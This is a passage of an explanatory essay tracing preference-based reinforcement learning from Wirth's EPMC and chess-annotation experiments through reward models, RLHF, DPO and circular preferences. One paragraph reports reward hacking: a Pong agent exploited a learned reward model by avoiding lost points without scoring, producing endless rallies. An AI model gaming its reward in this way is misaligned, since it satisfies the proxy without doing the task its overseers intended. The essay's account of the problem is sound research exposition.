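| −50 | 10 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| −10 | 2 | 20% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| −50 | 16.66 | 33% | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| −10 | 3.33 | 33% | 16.4% | 11.7% |

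The loss depends mainly on how much the penalties vary relative to their average, and it grows steadily as the variation increases. When the penalties were nearly uniform, EPMC did almost as well as SARSA. Even at the highest variation, with a mean penalty of −50, the loss was 53.9 points, only about the penalty for one extra step.

Graded preferences helped more here than in the three main tasks. At the highest variation, they removed about 30 percent of the loss. Wirth concluded overall that knowing the degree of a preference makes little difference. Given these results, that seems to hold best when rewards are close to uniform.

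The largest standard deviations, which Wirth calls extreme, are mild compared with the variation in rewards in some real problems. They are a third of the mean, so a penalty would have to be three standard deviations from the mean to reach zero, and almost none would turn into rewards. In the chemotherapy problem, the penalty for the patient's death could outweigh everything else in the trajectory. The grid test doesn't show how the numeric rule would perform with such a dominant penalty.

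## From action preferences to reward models and RLHF, 2014 to 2026

EPMC learns nothing about a state that only one of the compared trajectories visits, and it can't evaluate a new trajectory without the expert. Wirth gives these limits as the reason for turning to utility functions, which researchers now usually call reward models. A reward model gives each state or step a numeric score, so it can also score trajectories that nobody has judged.

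Suppose two runs of the robot on the slippery floor share only their start state. Both take ten steps, but the preferred run crosses two wet tiles and the other crosses six. EPMC can learn only about the opening action. A reward model with one value w for wet tiles and another value d for dry ones needs the preferred run to have the higher total:

2w + 8d > 6w + 4d, so d > w.

The model can now compare any two routes across the floor, including routes over tiles that neither run touched. However, a mistake about why the expert preferred one run affects those comparisons too. If the expert preferred the first run because it was quieter, not because it avoided wet tiles, the model will make the robot avoid wet tiles everywhere for no good reason.

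### Learning from chess annotations

Wirth and Fürnkranz used chess to study how well a program can learn such scores from real human judgements. They began this work in 2012 and published a larger version in 2015, which is included in Wirth's thesis. Chess players annotate games with standard symbols. "!!" marks a very good move, "??" marks a very poor one, and other symbols show that White or Black has a slight, moderate or decisive advantage. An annotator who marks a position has already thought about where it will lead, so the program doesn't have to solve the credit assignment problem.

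A commercial database of more than five million chess games contained 86,767 with annotations. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared annotations only within the same game, since one annotator may call an advantage "decisive" that another would call "moderate". This gave them 5.05 million comparisons between positions and 190,000 between moves. From these they learned weights for 16 features of a position, such as material and king safety. They took the features from Cuckoo, a strong open-source program, and had a version of Cuckoo with the learned weights play against the original, which used hand-tuned weights.

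The position comparisons produced much stronger play than the move comparisons, but the learned weights never matched the original ones. More data soon stopped helping, partly because people annotate only some kinds of position. Annotators will comment on a brilliant queen sacrifice but rarely point out that a player who has simply lost a queen is in trouble. The learned weight for material was therefore only 13 percent of the original. Wirth and Fürnkranz created extra examples by removing a piece from the losing side in positions that were already lost, which raised the weight to 34 percent and improved the program's play.

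The other difficulty was noise. When annotators gave one position a decisive advantage for White and another a decisive advantage for Black, Cuckoo's original evaluation agreed with their ordering 83 percent of the time. For slight advantages on each side, agreement fell to 61 percent. Wirth therefore tried a model in which a preference is more likely to be correct the further apart the two scores are:

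P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m · difference in score)),

where m sets how quickly the probability rises. This model played substantially better than one that ignored noise, though still worse than the original program.

Finally, Wirth removed every comparison that contradicted Cuckoo's original evaluation. A tenth of the remaining comparisons was enough to recover that evaluation, so Wirth concluded that the data weren't missing anything essential and that noise was the most serious problem. The test supports the conclusion about noise less well. All the remaining comparisons were consistent with Cuckoo's evaluation, so a learner with the same features was likely to end up close to it. Some of the removed comparisons may have been right, because a strong player can see an attack coming that a weighted sum of 16 features misses.

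### Inferring rewards from whole trajectories

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied a reward model to the kind of feedback that EPMC uses. One iteration of their method goes as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far.
2. Use its rewards to improve the policy.
3. Run the new policy to generate ten trajectories.
4. Ask the expert to compare the most promising one with the best trajectory so far.

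The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w holds the weights. If ψ(τ) is the discounted sum of these descriptions along a trajectory, a preference for τ₁ over τ₂ means that

w · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) > 0.

This is the general form of the inequality in the wet floor example. In the continuous tasks, each feature measures how close the state is to one of several hundred reference points, which the program picks from the states it has visited. Nearby states therefore get similar rewards without anyone having to divide the state space into cells.

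Many sets of weights can satisfy a handful of comparisons. The simplest version of the method limits the size of each weight and finds the weights that put the preferred trajectories furthest ahead, with violated comparisons counting double. A standard solver did this in less than 0.1 seconds. A Bayesian version, which considered many possible sets of weights, took 80 to 150 seconds and was not consistently better.

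With rewards available, the agent can learn from every step it takes, even in trajectories the expert never sees. It can also use the Bellman equation, which Fürnkranz and colleagues could not use in PBPI. The method needs no model of how the environment responds to actions, and it can choose any force within a range instead of one of three. To keep exploring, it limits how much the policy can change in one update. A policy that changed too fast would soon produce near-identical trajectories, and comparing those would teach the agent little.

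On acrobot, the new method had a median return of −211.3 after 15 iterations, compared with −385.2 for EPMC. Each step lowers the return by one, so the new method reached the goal about 174 steps sooner. Wirth later reported that an extended version needed at most a dozen comparisons on acrobot, where EPMC had needed hundreds.

Wirth attributes part of this improvement to how the policy was represented rather than to the reward model. The new method used a smooth function, while EPMC had to fill a table of 60,000 values. The new method also required far more computation. An iteration of the extended version took between one and 30 minutes, while EPMC could update its policy in a fraction of a second. The extra computation is still worthwhile if an expert's time costs more than a computer's.

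### Three things to learn from a preference

In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues sorted the field by what a program learns from preferences:

- **A policy.** The program looks directly for a policy that fits the expert's answers, as Wilson and colleagues did.
- **A preference model.** The program learns which of two actions is better in a given state and picks the action that does best overall. EPMC and PBPI belong here.
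- **A utility function.** The program learns numeric scores and then looks for a policy that scores well, as in the work of Akrour and colleagues and the 2016 method.

By then, the third approach, learning a utility function, was dominant, with 11 of the 15 entries in the survey's overview of algorithms using it. Only two learn a preference model, and Fürnkranz co-authored both. Wirth notes that preference models are faster to compute but usually need more preferences, which is a poor trade-off when people have to supply them.

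*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a review of ways to train agents with human help, uses the same three categories. Its example of a preference model is PBPI, not EPMC.

### Neural reward models and human judges

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, brought reward models to much larger problems: playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices by assigning a reward to each step. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to collect these predicted rewards.

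If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model assumes that

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A clip with a lead of 2 points has a probability of about 88 percent of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers this to about 84 percent. Without this assumption, the model would assign a probability near zero to a careless answer about two very different clips.

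"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) does not cite EPMC. It describes its basic approach as the same as that of Akrour and colleagues, and its way of asking for feedback as closely following that of Wilson and colleagues. It does cite Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey from 2013 and the 2016 method by Wirth and colleagues. EPMC was an earlier attempt at the same problem, but these citations give no sign that RLHF grew out of it.

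The two methods divide credit similarly. EPMC's probabilistic rule gives every shared state the same credit. In the neural model, one comparison raises the predicted reward of every step in the winning clip by the same amount and lowers that of every step in the losing clip. Both methods learn which steps mattered only from what appears more often on the winning side over many comparisons. EPMC needs exactly the same state to recur, whereas a neural network can pool evidence from states that look alike. Reinforcement learning then works out which earlier actions lead to the rewarded steps.

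This also removes EPMC's requirement that both trajectories start in the same state. The clips generally began in different states, which makes people's answers harder to interpret, but Christiano and colleagues found that their method still worked.

EPMC's numeric rule relies on how long each trajectory lasted. Christiano and colleagues removed this information by making all episodes equally long, because ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals something about the task. The agent then had to learn from the human answers that falling was bad.

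On most of the robot tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as those of a perfect simulated expert, except on one task, where they were more useful. On that task, people had been told to favour a four-legged robot that stood upright, which turned out to be helpful guidance. One of the researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which it would be hard to write a reward, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

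Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q\*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The 2016 method needed far fewer comparisons, but each comparison here took only three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, the human answers cost about $36 and the computing about $25.

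A learned reward model can also go wrong in a way that EPMC's table can't, because the agent may find behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons of the agent's new behaviour during training helped to correct such errors. Asking about the latest policy also worked better in Wirth's experiments with EPMC.

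### Credit assignment in language models

RLHF later became a standard way to train language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well.

EPMC would learn very little from such comparisons. A language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token, a word or part of one. Two responses may begin with the same words, but once they differ they can never return to a shared state. EPMC could therefore learn only about the first token that differs, even if the important mistake came three paragraphs later.

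A reward model removes the need for shared states, but it doesn't fully solve the credit assignment problem. It usually gives one score to the finished response, so the reinforcement learning algorithm still has to estimate how much each token contributed to that score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. It starts with a copy of the language model, called the reference model, and adjusts the original so that preferred responses become more likely relative to the copy. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it treats the probability that a person prefers y₁ as

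σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other raises the predicted preference from 50 to about 53 percent.

DPO learns a policy directly. Like EPMC, it has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that a hidden reward explains people's choices. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a comparison affects every token in both responses. DPO doesn't need shared states because a neural network generalizes from one text to another. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas EPMC keeps generating new trajectories to compare.

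Wirth and Fürnkranz also returned to learning without a reward model. In 2018, with Tobias Joppen, they adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures, so that it needs only comparisons between outcomes. The search tries two actions from the same point in the tree and records which one leads to the preferred outcome. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it performed about as well as ordinary tree search with numeric scores. EPMC learns a policy for the whole task, while this method plans from the current state and needs a simulator to do so. It also needs so many comparisons that a program would normally have to supply them.

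Knox and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn scores closer to advantages than to rewards. This would happen if people judge behaviour by regret but the model is trained as if they added up rewards. An advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state, including its later consequences. EPMC tries to estimate something similar with its relative Q-values. If Knox and colleagues are right, an agent could pick the action with the highest learned score, as EPMC does, instead of running reinforcement learning on top.

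### Preferences that no single score can express

Even when a numeric return does lie behind every answer, knowing only which trajectory is better may not be enough to identify a best policy. Xu and colleagues proved this in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020). Suppose three policies each produce one of three returns with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
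|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the expert always prefers the higher return, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five out of nine comparisons. The preferences are circular even though the average returns are equal. The simulated expert in the EPMC experiments followed this rule. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the size of the difference in return affects how often the expert prefers the better trajectory. They could then prove that their algorithms find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of comparisons.

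Some preferences don't come from a single score. The chemotherapy comparisons, for example, don't determine how to trade off toxicity against tumour size. Wirth and colleagues point out that no method with a utility function could produce a range of policies for such trade-offs. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable, but left those answers out of the training data. People can also prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no set of scores can reproduce.

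In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup proved that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the goal. This gives researchers a reason to keep working on methods that learn directly from comparisons. EPMC does so only partly, because its table can record a circular preference, but EPMC loses that information when it reduces the table to one score per action.
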